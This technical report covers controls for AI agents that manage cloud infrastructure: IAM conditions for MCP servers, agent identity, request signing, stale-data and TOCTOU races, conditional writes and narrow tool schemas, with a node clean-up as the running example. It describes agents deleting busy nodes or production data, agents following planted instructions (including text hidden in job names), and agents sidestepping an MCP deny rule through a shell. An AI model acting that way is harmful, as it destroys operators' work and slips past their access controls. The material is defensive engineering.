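AWS also runs its own MCP servers, one of which has a tool that can call any AWS operation (over 15,000, according to AWS). The tool's name and schema therefore give a gateway very little to filter on, and IAM has to provide nearly all of the restriction. The managed servers mark each request they forward with `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, so a policy can let an engineer delete files herself but deny the deletion when her agent requests it through one of these servers.

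The mark is missing when the agent takes another route. For example, if the agent runs `aws s3 rm` in a shell with the engineer's credentials, the request goes straight to AWS, and a rule that denies marked requests does not block it. A team that relies on such a rule also has to remove the shell tool or limit what the credentials allow. If a team runs its own MCP server, the server's code can attach a similar mark, but the mark is only as trustworthy as that code.

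Older policies may also have stopped working. AWS once offered permissions specific to its MCP server, such as `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp`, which organisations could deny to block agents. AWS now warns that these permissions no longer have any effect, so existing rules that deny them no longer block agents.

### What access rules leave out

An access check uses the caller's identity, the action, the target and sometimes context such as the network address, but not the reason for the request. AWS describes four ways an agent might misuse a permission it legitimately holds: it may misread the user's request, follow instructions planted by an attacker, draw a wrong conclusion, or use a tool that someone has tampered with. In one example, an agent analysing storage costs decides that production data is unused and deletes it. IAM could not distinguish that deletion request from one an engineer intended.

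AWS therefore advises teams to assume that an agent could use every permission it has, and to set permissions according to how much damage they could accept. This advice is sound for the read-only agent but less helpful for one that must remove nodes, because permission to remove an idle node also lets the agent remove a busy one.

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent always holds, from task-bound authority, which would cover one task and end with it. Its software currently enforces only standing authority. Administrators list the tools that an agent may call and mark some as needing approval. The software checks these rules at each call, so a change can take effect immediately. Even a task-bound token could restrict only named actions and resources. A goal such as "reduce our cloud bill safely" is free text, and Kubernetes cannot check a deletion against it.

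### The agent's own identity or the user's

An agent can access the cluster under its own identity or under the identity of the person it is working for. Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* allows either, or both together. The choice affects what the agent may do and whose name the audit log records for each request.

If the clean-up agent has its own service account, it has the same permissions whoever gives it work. The team can make those permissions narrower than any engineer's, and the agent can run overnight without anyone logged in. But as with any shared account, only the agent's own software can stop an intern from using the agent to remove a node that Kubernetes would not let her remove herself. The log will show only the agent's account unless that software also records who asked.

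With delegated identity, the agent acts as the user and can do no more than she can. The intern's agent cannot remove the node, and the log includes her name. But a user may have far more access than the task needs. AWS warns that developers often give coding assistants their own administrator credentials, which were designed for a person who would exercise judgement. In the log, a removal the agent chose by mistake may also look like the engineer's own action.

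A log can sometimes record both. When an agent uses a managed AWS MCP server, the AWS audit log, CloudTrail, includes entries like this one, shortened here:

```json
"userIdentity": {
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/developer-session",
  "invokedBy": "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com"
}
```

The first field identifies the session the request ran under, and the second shows that the request came through the MCP server. AWS classifies these calls as data events, so an organisation must turn on data event logging to record them. The entry doesn't include what the engineer asked for or why the model chose that call.

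Shared roles make attribution harder. Zuplo's *Authenticate an MCP server with AWS IAM (SigV4)* argues that a shared role cannot identify the person behind a call, because every agent that uses the role has the same identifier. Zuplo, which sells a gateway that logs individual users, slightly overstates the problem. The `developer-session` part of the entry above is a session name, and a team can choose a different one for each agent or each night's run. But the software that requests the credentials normally picks the name, so the name is useful for tracing faults but is weaker proof of who was responsible.

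A single agent may need to act both as the user and under its own identity. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes a company agent with four MCP servers. The agent searches documents and uses a ticketing service as the employee, so it gets only what she could access herself, but it queries a fixed set of database tables under its own identity. It can only propose emails. Once an employee approves one, separate software obtains a token in her name and sends the email, so the agent never has a credential for sending mail.

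The email design would also suit daytime node removals. The agent would propose removing node-17, an engineer would approve, and the team's software would check the node again and remove it under her identity. Nobody is there to approve removals overnight, so the clean-up needs its own identity, with narrow permissions and a distinct session name for each run.

A token can also identify the user and each agent in the chain. AGNTCY gives an example of such a token, which permits only the restart of one named service, but it does not yet issue them. A draft framework published through the IETF (2026) applies existing OAuth and software identity standards to agents rather than defining a new protocol.

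### Request signing and the MCP authorisation flow

MCP's authorisation flow does not match the way AWS normally authenticates requests. An MCP client sends a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. AWS uses Signature Version 4 (SigV4), in which the caller signs each request with a secret key and never sends the key itself. The caller derives a signing key in four steps and then signs a summary of the request:

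```
k1 = HMAC("AWS4" + secret, date)
k2 = HMAC(k1, region)
k3 = HMAC(k2, service)
k4 = HMAC(k3, "aws4_request")
signature = HMAC(k4, summary_of_request)
```

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key with a message to produce a code that is infeasible to forge without the key. The summary of the request includes a hash of its body. AWS recalculates the code and refuses the request if the two codes differ. An attacker who intercepts a signed request to read node-17 therefore cannot change it into a request to remove node-17. A stolen bearer token, by contrast, works for any call it permits until it expires.

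Because MCP makes authorisation optional, a server that relies on SigV4 can still conform to the specification. But Zuplo reports that no MCP client can sign requests this way. Zuplo's *MCP authentication* describes similar limits for the identity systems of Google Cloud and Azure, where a company's own software can obtain tokens but ordinary chat and desktop clients cannot.

Until July 2026, connecting an assistant to AWS's main MCP server required extra software, usually a small proxy on the engineer's own machine that signed each request with her AWS credentials. The proxy works only with clients that can start a local program. A central gateway can sign the requests instead, as LiteLLM's *MCP* documentation describes, but a gateway that uses one set of credentials has the same drawback as any shared account.

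AWS then added OAuth to the server, as Classmethod (2026) reported on 10 July. An engineer can now use the usual MCP browser login. Her client receives an access token that lasts an hour and can renew it for up to 12 hours. According to AWS, the token adds no permissions, and her existing IAM policies still determine which calls are allowed. Unattended software can use its SigV4 credentials to request a token that lasts up to an hour, and can request another when that one expires. The overnight clean-up could use this method without anyone having to log in.

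If an administrator revokes the engineer's refresh token, her client cannot obtain new access tokens, but an existing one can keep working for up to an hour. To stop an agent immediately, AWS recommends adding an IAM policy that denies all requests from the affected login session.

The two systems still differ on registration. AWS lets clients register through Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP deprecated in July, and accepts only clients it has approved. A team that has written its own agent has to contact AWS support before it can use the browser login, so it will often be quicker to connect by requesting tokens with SigV4 credentials.

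## What goes wrong when an agent acts on out-of-date data, and what prevents it?

An agent can destroy the job on node-17 in two ways. It can rely on a reading from earlier in the conversation instead of calling `get_node_status` again, or it can take a new reading and still remove a busy node because the scheduler starts a job between the reading and the removal. A model with a better sense of time would make the first error less often, but it could not prevent the second, because a job may start while the model is still writing its tool call.

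### Relying on an old result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't require tool results to include a time to live, so the model usually has to judge whether an earlier result in the conversation is still valid.

*Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on this judgement. A larger version of the study, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, appeared at a conference in July 2026. Its dataset, TicToc, covers 76 scenarios, from airline baggage rules to intensive-care monitors. In one scenario, similar to the cluster, an agent routes work according to the current load on each server.

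TicToc contains 1,864 trajectories, which are conversations that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers filtered. In each one, the agent calls a tool, and the user later asks something that the earlier result could answer if it were still true. Every trajectory comes in three versions that differ in the time before the user's last message, which makes 5,592 samples. The average gap depends on how quickly the data changes:

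| Data changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| From time to time | Hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Quickly | Load on a server | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid crowd workers read the conversations with their timestamps and chose whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool in each sample. They could mark a choice as uncertain. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples with a clear preference. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

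According to co-author Zahra Sodagar's summary of *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026), people preferred a new tool call in 1,112 samples and a direct answer in 1,904. The paper's main text gives thresholds for sorting the samples that run the opposite way to the scale in its appendix, where 0 means a direct answer and 3 means a tool call. The counts are probably the right way round, because the 2025 version had 232 samples that favoured a direct answer and 1,147 that favoured a call, and Cheng and colleagues planned to add more of the rarer kind. They also raised the number of scenarios with slowly changing data from 7 to 29.

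#### How often models agreed with people

The study scores each model by its normalised alignment rate:

alignment rate = ½ × ( *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*) + *TN* / (*TN* + *FP*) )

Among samples where people preferred a tool call, *TP* counts those where the model made one and *FN* those where it did not. Among samples where people preferred a direct answer, *TN* counts those where the model made no call and *FP* those where it made one. The formula averages the model's success rates on the two groups, so the larger group does not dominate the score. A model that always calls a tool, never calls one, or decides at random scores 50%.

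Without timestamps, the 18 models scored close to 50%, as expected, since people could not judge the age of a result without a clock either. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Many models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often in all cases, including those where people saw no need. When software calculated the elapsed time and put "2 minutes passed" in front of the message, a few models improved by 1 to 4% and most did not improve. Difficulty subtracting times therefore explains little of the gap between models and people.

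Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when Cheng and colleagues compared conversations with similar time gaps. The models seem to have used the number of messages as a crude substitute for elapsed time. In an experiment with one small model, Qwen3-8B, enabling long step-by-step reasoning brought almost no improvement. According to Sodagar's summary, models sometimes reasoned that a call was necessary and then did not make it, or reasoned that it was unnecessary and then made it.

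The tested models include OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both from 2025, and small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Models have improved a lot since then, so 65% may be too low for the model behind a new agent. A team can measure the figure for its own agent by replaying old clean-ups with different delays between the read and the removal.

The alignment rate also gives unnecessary checks and skipped checks equal weight, but the operations team should not. An unnecessary check of node-17 wastes about a second, while skipping a necessary one may kill a job that has run for hours. A model that always takes a new reading before a removal would score 50% on TicToc and still be the better choice for the clean-up.

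#### Prompts, training and plain code

A general reminder in the prompt that the environment may change and that the model should consider elapsed time had no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples helped the strongest reasoning models but did little for the others. In one example, soil that was wet five minutes ago is still wet, but the agent should measure it again after four days.

Training worked for more models. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two responses. All five improved substantially on the other 26 scenarios, which included the load balancer. These test scenarios came from the same dataset and had the same format as the training scenarios, so the result is weaker evidence about an agent that manages a real cluster.

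Judging whether data is out of date is much easier when the model is given a limit. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks in which the prompt states the relevant rule, such as how long a cached result remains valid, and the model picks an action from a list. After training with timestamps in the prompt, the model chose correctly in 98.9% of cases. TicToc is harder because the model has to work out for itself how quickly the data changes.

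But a team that can state the limit does not need a model to apply it. Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because they consider it more transparent and reliable. For the clean-up, the host could remove any status reading from the conversation after 30 seconds, or the removal tool could refuse to act on a reading older than that. Either rule takes a few lines of code and works the same way every night, as long as the reading includes the time it was observed.

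### A change between the check and the action

If the agent had followed such a rule and called `get_node_status` again at 14:01:14, one second before the removal, the result would still have shown no jobs, because the monitoring system had last sampled node-17 at 14:01:00. Even a direct query to the scheduler at 14:01:09 would have been one second too early to show any jobs.

An agent that acts on out-of-date data has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which a condition may change after it is checked but before the agent acts on it. Operating systems have had this problem for decades. For example, a privileged program checks that a user may read the file at a certain path and then opens that path. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to a secret one between the two steps, the program opens the secret file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI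 Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found only two papers on TOCTOU problems among 39 on the software layer in which agents run their actions. It attributes both these problems and permissions that outlast their purpose to checking a fact once and then trusting it indefinitely.

#### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of such gaps from the AgentDojo tasks. They kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls and involve no planted instructions. In 56 of them, they judged that an early call reads something, a later call relies on it, and a change in between could make the later call wrong. They then tried three countermeasures on an agent that ran on GPT-4o:

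| Countermeasure | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request so that the agent checks immediately before it acts, or acts in one step | Plans with a vulnerable gap fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | Software halts the agent before it completes a pair of calls that GPT-4o has labelled as risky | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans |
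| Fused tools | One tool performs both calls, without the model in between | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

State monitoring did badly because it assessed pairs of tools using only their descriptions. Whether a calendar entry matters to a later email depends on the user's request, which the monitor did not use.

With all three countermeasures, the share of executed trajectories with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If the percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the difference is about three tasks, too few for a firm conclusion. Lilienthal and Hong do not explain how the 12% relates to the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the tasks. They also count sequences in which a change could do harm, not changes that did. The more useful result is that the gap fell by 95% in the combined test, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

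#### Fused tools

To see what a shorter gap is worth, suppose that jobs arrive on node-17 at random, one every ten minutes on average. The chance that a job arrives during a gap of *t* seconds is then

1 − e^(−*t*/600).

The chance that a removal loses a job is about 12% with the original gap of 75 seconds between sample and removal. It falls to 0.3% with a gap of 1.77 seconds, and to about 0.013%, or one removal in 7,500, with a gap of 0.08 seconds. With the 0.08-second gap, a team that removes twenty nodes a night would lose a job roughly once a year.

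A `remove_node` tool that queries the scheduler before each removal is a fused tool in this sense. Its data source matters as much as its speed, because if it queried the monitoring system instead, it could read a sample up to 60 seconds old and then delete the node within a tenth of a second.

A fused tool prevents the agent from doing anything else between the two steps, but the cluster's scheduler runs independently and can start a job in the remaining 0.08 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong describe fused tools as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between the steps, which is true only of the agent. The estimate of one removal in 7,500 also assumes that jobs arrive by chance. Someone who wanted to disrupt the clean-up could submit jobs whenever the agent was about to act.

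#### Web pages that change under a browser agent

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate websites through a browser. Such an agent takes a screenshot or reads the page's structure, spends several seconds deciding what to do, then clicks. On the Forbes homepage, an advertisement can load during those seconds and cover the place the agent meant to click, so the click opens the advertisement.

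The researchers sort the changes into three types. A pop-up or a shift in layout can put a different button where the agent is about to click. A price or an account balance can change while the button stays in place. A one-time code can expire, and an agent that simply retries may lock itself out. The researchers built a benchmark, DynWeb, from synthetic pages and real websites, and found that the weakness was widespread across ten popular open-source agents.

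The attacker controls a website that the agent visits but has no access to the agent, its prompt or its model. The attack uses no hidden instructions, so a filter that searches for them would not find any. The page only has to change at the right moment, in a way that looks normal to a human visitor.

Jiang and colleagues express the weakness as a condition on an action *a* that the agent chose in state *s_c* and carries out in state *s_u*:

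*s_c* ≠ *s_u* and Bind(*a*, *s_c*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s_u*).

Bind is the concrete element or value that the action refers to. The condition fits a case in which someone replaces node-17 with a new machine of the same name, so that the agent removes the wrong machine. It fits the original incident less well, because the name referred to the same machine throughout but the reason for removing it changed. A tool needs to guard against changes in both the target and the reason for the action.

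As a defence, the researchers attach monitors to the page while the agent is planning. Just before the click, a validator looks for changes that could affect it. If it finds any, it cancels the click and notifies the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds, much as a fused tool does. Some gap remains because browsers offer no way to freeze a page or to click only if the page is unchanged. Databases and many infrastructure APIs do support conditional operations like this.

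### Conditional writes

A conditional write is a request to change data only if a stated condition still holds. The system that stores the data tests the condition and makes the change in a single step, so no other change can happen in between. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) lists several forms, including HTTP's `If-Match`, `resourceVersion` in Kubernetes and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB.

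The usual condition is a version number. Suppose that the scheduler keeps one record for each node, including the number of running jobs, and gives the record a new version whenever anything in it changes. The clean-up would then run as follows:

- 14:00:40. The agent reads the scheduler's record of node-17. It shows no running jobs and has version 41.
- 14:01:10. The scheduler starts a job on node-17 and saves the record as version 42.
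- 14:01:15. The agent asks the scheduler to remove node-17 if its record still has version 41. The scheduler finds version 42 and refuses.
- 14:01:16. The agent reads the record again, finds one running job and leaves the node alone.

The job survives because the request includes the version on which the agent based its decision. The condition doesn't make the agent's reading any newer at 14:01:15, or the model any faster to decide. It also doesn't depend on clocks. If nothing had changed since 14:00:40, the removal would have been safe even an hour later, whereas a 30-second age limit would have rejected the reading.

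HTTP has supported this since the late 1990s. A server can attach an entity tag, or `ETag`, to a response as a label for the current version:

```http
GET /nodes/node-17

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
ETag: "41"

{"node": "node-17", "running_jobs": 0}
```

The client returns the label in an `If-Match` header when it requests a change. If the label no longer matches, the server answers with status 412 and changes nothing:

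```http
DELETE /nodes/node-17
If-Match: "41"

HTTP/1.1 412 Precondition Failed
```

MCP has no standard field for such a version in a tool call. A tool author has to make the reading tool return the version and the writing tool accept it as an argument, as in `remove_node(node="node-17", expected_version="41")`. The model then has to copy the version correctly. The author can avoid this by having the MCP server store the version under the handle that `inspect_node` returns, so the model passes only the handle.

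The system that holds the record has to make the comparison, because a comparison in the MCP server followed by an ordinary deletion would leave the same gap as any other separate check. The scheduler must also update that record whenever it starts a job. If it starts the job first and updates the record a second later, it leaves a gap of one second.

#### What to do after a refusal

Many programs respond to a version conflict by fetching the new version and sending the request again. If the host did this for node-17, it would resubmit the removal with version 42, and the scheduler would accept it and kill the job. The agent or the tool has to check again whether the node is idle before any retry. The refusal should therefore include the current number of jobs as well as the new version.

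A fused tool can handle the whole sequence:

```python
def remove_node_if_idle(node):
    record = scheduler.get(node)
    if record.running_jobs > 0:
        return error(f"{node} has {record.running_jobs} running jobs")
    return scheduler.delete(node, if_version=record.version)
```

At 14:01:15, this tool would have found the new job at its second line and stopped. If the job had started between the check and the deletion, the version would have changed and the scheduler would have rejected the deletion, without the model ever handling a version number.

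Conditions also make retries safer. If a client repeats a conditional removal of node-17 after a new machine has taken that name, the scheduler will reject the request unless it has reused an old version number for the new machine's record.

#### The same request in Kubernetes

Every object in Kubernetes has a `resourceVersion`, which changes whenever the stored object changes, and a `uid`, which stays the same for the life of the object and never passes to another. A client can make a deletion depend on both:

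```json
{
  "apiVersion": "v1",
  "kind": "DeleteOptions",
  "preconditions": {
    "uid": "5d0e6c1a-93f4-4b7e-8a21-0c7d5b9e2f16",
    "resourceVersion": "41"
  }
}
```

If the `uid` or `resourceVersion` differs from the stored object's, Kubernetes refuses the request with status 409 (Conflict). The `uid` check protects a new machine that has taken the name `node-17`. The `resourceVersion` check protects against changes to the node's object, but the change that matters most to the clean-up does not alter that object.

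### When a version check fails

#### The relevant fact is in another record

A job on Kubernetes runs in a pod, a group of one or more containers run together. The pod's object records which node it is on, so when the Kubernetes scheduler places a pod on node-17, it updates the pod's object and need not change the node's. Node-17's object can therefore still be at version 41 while a job is running on the node. A deletion conditional on version 41 will then succeed and kill the job, as the deletion without the condition did.

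Checking the pod's version doesn't help either, because the pod wasn't on node-17 when the agent looked. A version check can detect that a record the agent read has changed, but not that someone has since added a new one.

The team can solve this by preventing new jobs before it counts the existing ones:

1. The tool marks node-17 as unschedulable, which Kubernetes calls cordoning, and notes the node's new version.
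2. It waits a few seconds for any pod that the scheduler was already placing, and then lists the pods on node-17.
3. If any of them belongs to a job, the tool removes the mark and reports that the node is busy.
4. Otherwise it deletes node-17 on condition that the `uid` and the new version still match.

The mark is part of the node's object, so the condition in the last step detects whether someone has removed it in the meantime. Some pods can still start on a cordoned node, such as those an administrator assigns to it by name.

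Cordoning works like a lock because the tool blocks new jobs from the node before examining it. If the tool crashes after cordoning node-17, the node will accept no new jobs until someone removes the cordon. This reduces the team's capacity somewhat but destroys no work. A separate program that removes old cordons would limit the loss.

#### Irrelevant changes cause refusals

A version check can also refuse a safe removal. If an engineer adds a label to node-17 after the model reads its record, the version changes from 41 to 42 and the check refuses the removal, even though the node is still idle. Frequent updates can make every removal fail. This would happen if a monitoring program wrote each machine's temperature into its record every 10 seconds and the model took 35 seconds between reading the record and requesting the removal.

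*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* asks which condition an agent's software should check at the moment of a change, and tests three. One is a global counter that goes up with any change anywhere. Another covers only the records that the agent read, which is what the version of node-17 does. The last is a predicate, meaning the actual requirement, such as "no running jobs". For the clean-up, they would behave as follows:

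| Change after the reading | Global counter | Version of node-17 | Predicate "no running jobs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job starts on node-17 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| An engineer adds a label to node-17 | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A job starts on node-18 | Refuses | Allows | Allows |

Only the change in the top row makes the removal wrong, so the predicate is the most accurate of the three here. If the scheduler keeps its records in a database, it could test the predicate as part of the deletion:

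```sql
DELETE FROM nodes
WHERE name = 'node-17'
  AND running_jobs = 0
  AND reserved_by IS NULL;
```

The scheduler would shut the machine down only if this statement deleted a row. The statement doesn't need a version or an earlier reading, so it doesn't matter how old the agent's data is.

A predicate checks only the conditions its author thought of. Without the line about reservations, the statement would delete a node that the database team had reserved a minute earlier. A version check would have caught that change without anyone listing it, as long as the reservation was part of the record. The predicate is the better choice for a narrow task such as the clean-up, where the team can write down every requirement. A version check suits an agent that weighs many facts in ways nobody can list in advance. A tool can also use both, but it will then refuse more often.

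#### Two removals that are each correct

Suppose the team wants at least one idle node in the batch pool at all times. Node-17 and node-18 are both idle, and two agents are cleaning up at once. Each agent reads both records and concludes that it may remove one node, since the other will remain. One agent removes node-17 on condition that node-17's version is unchanged, and the other removes node-18 on condition that node-18's version is unchanged. Neither version has changed, so both removals succeed and the pool has no idle node left.

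Database engineers call this write skew. It occurs when two operations read the same data, write to different records, and together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Some databases offer serializable isolation, which detects the conflict and cancels one of the operations. Without such a database, the team can give the whole pool a version number that changes with every removal, and reject any removal based on an old version. The second removal would then fail, and that agent would have to recount the idle nodes.

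#### Agents that read but do not write

Software that checks versions usually does so when a program writes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that only reads can avoid the check. In one test, a reporter agent writes a ticket twice. A triage agent reads the first version and passes the matter to another agent. Because the triage agent has written nothing, the software never checks whether the version it read is current.

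The clean-up would have the same fault if one agent inspected the nodes and gave another only a list of names to remove. If the second agent fetched the versions itself just before the removals, every version check would pass, even for a node that had become busy since the inspection. The inspecting agent therefore has to pass on each record's version with its name, or the removing agent has to check again that each node is idle.

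The same study also tried locks, which an agent must obtain before reading. An agent that fails to get the lock drops its operation, so it never acts on data that someone else is changing. In a test with heavy competition, where one agent edits a document and another reviews it, both the lock and the version check discarded the reviewer's work in every session. The version check rejected the work only after the model had done it. This wastes more time for agents than for ordinary programs, because each attempt may take a model many seconds.

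### Transactions for agents

A clean-up involves many reads and removals, but a conditional write protects only one change at a time. Databases can group several operations into a transaction, which has four guaranteed properties known as ACID. Atomicity means that either all the changes take effect or none do. Consistency means that the result satisfies the database's rules. Isolation means that simultaneous transactions do not interfere with each other. Durability means that completed changes survive a crash.

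Several papers from 2026 propose something similar for agents. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a transaction as a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of the model's input, its action and the environment's response. The transaction commits, making its changes final, only if it meets the task's conditions and preserves the rules that must always hold. For the clean-up, these could require that every removed node was idle and that the pool keeps one spare.

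A database can undo its own changes, but much of what an agent does happens elsewhere. *Atomix* (2026) notes that restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint resets its memory but does not recall an email, cancel a booking or reverse an update to a remote system. Nor would it undo the removal of node-17. The team can rent another machine, but the job's unsaved work is gone.

*Cordon* (2026), a system unrelated to the Kubernetes operation of that name, therefore treats the two kinds of change differently. It can roll back local files and data. It stages external effects, which means that it holds them until the transaction has passed its checks. It commits a transaction *T* only if

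valid(*T*, *C_t*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

where *E* stands for the external effects, and *W* and *D* for the local state that it can restore. *C_t* consists of the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy at the time of the commit. Like the final check in CONTINUITY, this one covers a withdrawn permission but not the state of the cluster, so the team would have to add the test for running jobs to the validation itself.

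Each staged removal needs its own condition, which the scheduler tests when the software releases the removal. Without these conditions, staging could make the problem of acting on out-of-date data worse. If the agent inspects 50 nodes at 20 seconds each, and the software holds all the removals until the end, the reading for the first node will be over 16 minutes old when its removal runs.

*Atomix* uses adapters around the tools to record what each transaction reads and what it may change. The software that coordinates the agents then seals the transaction, which completes this list and prevents further additions. Irreversible effects wait until earlier conflicting work has finished. With two clean-up agents, this could make the second removal wait for the first, and a new check of the pool would then show that only one idle node was left. The tools need no changes, but every call has to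 pass through an adapter. If an engineer removed node-18 from her own terminal, *Atomix* would have no record of it.

A system that can neither test a condition nor delay an effect can only compensate, which means taking a second action to repair the damage of the first. If removing node-17 kills a job, the scheduler could requeue the job and run it on another node. This may be less work than any of the checks above when the job takes two minutes, but if it has run for nine hours without saving its progress, the team would lose nine hours of computation.

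## What does a narrow tool with a stated policy and source metadata look like?

A conditional write protects the job on node-17 only if the agent's tools pass the node's version from the status reading to the removal request. The operations team can do this with two tools. `get_node_status` returns the scheduler's record of one node and source metadata, which shows where the data came from and when it was current. `remove_idle_node` removes one node under a stated policy, meaning its description states the limits on its use. An MCP tool definition has no standard field for a scope, a source or a maximum age, so the team has to write these into the schemas and descriptions.

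### A tool that reads one node

```json
{
  "name": "get_node_status",
  "description": "Returns the current status of one node. Changes nothing. Requires the scope nodes:read. Do not rely on a result more than max_age_seconds after observed_at; call this tool again.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "node": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^node-[0-9]{1,4}$" }
    },
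    "required": ["node"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "outputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "node": { "type": "string" },
      "running_jobs": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
      "reserved": { "type": "boolean" },
      "source": { "enum": ["scheduler", "monitoring"] },
      "observed_at": { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" },
      "max_age_seconds": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0 },
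      "version": { "type": ["string", "null"] }
    },
    "required": ["node", "running_jobs", "reserved", "source",
                 "observed_at", "max_age_seconds", "version"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true, "openWorldHint": false }
}
```

A call for node-17 at 14:00:40 would return this structured content:

```json
{
  "node": "node-17",
  "running_jobs": 0,
  "reserved": false,
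  "source": "scheduler",
  "observed_at": "2026-10-07T14:00:40Z",
  "max_age_seconds": 30,
  "version": "41"
}
```

The result repeats the node's name because an agent may request the status of fifty nodes at once, and the model could otherwise match a count to the wrong node.

When the scheduler does not respond, the tool falls back on the monitoring system, whose samples can be 60 seconds old. The model needs the `source` field to distinguish the two kinds of reading. The tool returns a version only with the scheduler's data. If it combined a monitoring sample from 14:01:00, showing no jobs, with the scheduler's version 42 from 14:01:12, the pair would describe a state that never existed. A removal that relied on version 42 alone would then succeed and kill the job that had started between the two readings. Monitoring readings have `version` set to null, so they cannot support a removal.

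With `observed_at` and `max_age_seconds`, the model does not have to guess how quickly the data goes out of date, which models do badly. The age limit runs from the time of observation, whereas MCP's `ttlMs` runs from when the client receives the result. The team has to choose the limit. If jobs again arrive once every ten minutes on average, an agent that always waited the full 30 seconds would have about one in twenty removals refused.

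The output schema requires the server to return all seven fields, but it may not enforce their formats. MCP uses a version of JSON Schema in which `format` is only a description by default, so a validator may accept "this afternoon" as the value of `observed_at` unless the developer turns on format checking.

The tool also leaves out job names, because an attacker can hide an instruction in a name but not in a count or a true-or-false value. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to sanitise tool outputs, and the simplest way to do this is to omit free text that the agent doesn't need.

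### A tool that removes one idle node

```json
{
  "name": "remove_idle_node",
  "description": "Removes one idle node from the batch pool and erases its disk. Requires the scope nodes:remove. Refuses if the node has a running job, is reserved, is outside the batch pool, or has changed since expected_version. All callers together may remove five nodes a night. After a refusal, leave the node alone unless a new reading shows it idle.",
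  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "node": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^node-[0-9]{1,4}$" },
      "expected_version": {
        "type": "string",
        "pattern": "^[0-9]+$",
        "description": "The version from get_node_status"
      }
    },
    "required": ["node", "expected_version"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "destructiveHint": true, "idempotentHint": true, "openWorldHint": false
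  }
}
```

The description makes several promises, and the function behind the tool has to keep them:

```python
def remove_idle_node(node, expected_version, caller):
    require_scope(caller, "nodes:remove")
    record = scheduler.get(node)
    if record.version != expected_version:
        return refuse("The node has changed since your reading", record)
    if record.pool != "batch" or record.reserved:
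        return refuse("Policy protects this node", record)
    if record.running_jobs > 0:
        return refuse("The node is busy", record)
    if not nightly_quota.take():
        return refuse("No removals left tonight", record)
    if not scheduler.delete(node, if_version=record.version):
        nightly_quota.give_back()
        return refuse("The node changed during the removal", record)
    return removed(node)
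```

The first version comparison catches changes made since the agent read the node, and the condition on the deletion catches changes made after that comparison. If the model copies the wrong version from one call to the next, the first comparison fails and the node is not deleted. A client could copy the value more reliably, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard way to request this. Its draft extension for file transfers lets a server mark an argument for the client to fill in, but only for files.

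The function deducts one removal from the nightly quota before deleting a node and restores it if the deletion fails. If it updated the count only after deleting, two agents could each see one removal left and together remove a sixth node. The count must be kept in storage shared by every copy of the server, because successive requests may reach different copies.

`refuse` returns the current record along with the reason, so at 14:01:15 the agent would learn that node-17 has one running job. The type of error used to send the refusal can affect whether the model sees it. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a value outside its permitted range. Clients SHOULD show execution errors to the model, but they only MAY show protocol errors. A refusal sent as a protocol error might therefore never reach the model, and the agent could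 repeat the call.

Some parts of the two definitions bind the agent, while others only inform the model:

| Part of the definition | Error it prevents | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| `pattern` on `node` | The model writes a list, a wildcard or a command | The server's input validation |
| `additionalProperties: false` | The model invents an argument such as `force` and assumes it worked | The server's input validation |
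| `source` | The model takes a monitoring sample for the scheduler's record | Nothing, though the null version blocks a removal |
| `observed_at` and `max_age_seconds` | The model relies on an old reading | Nothing, unless the host deletes expired readings |
| `version` and `expected_version` | The agent removes a node that has changed | The function and the scheduler |
| Scope in the description | The agent plans work that its token does not permit | The token check; the sentence only informs |
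| Limits in the description | The agent plans removals that the tool will refuse | The function; the sentences only inform |
| Advice after a refusal | The agent resubmits the removal with a new version | Nothing, but the function checks for jobs again |

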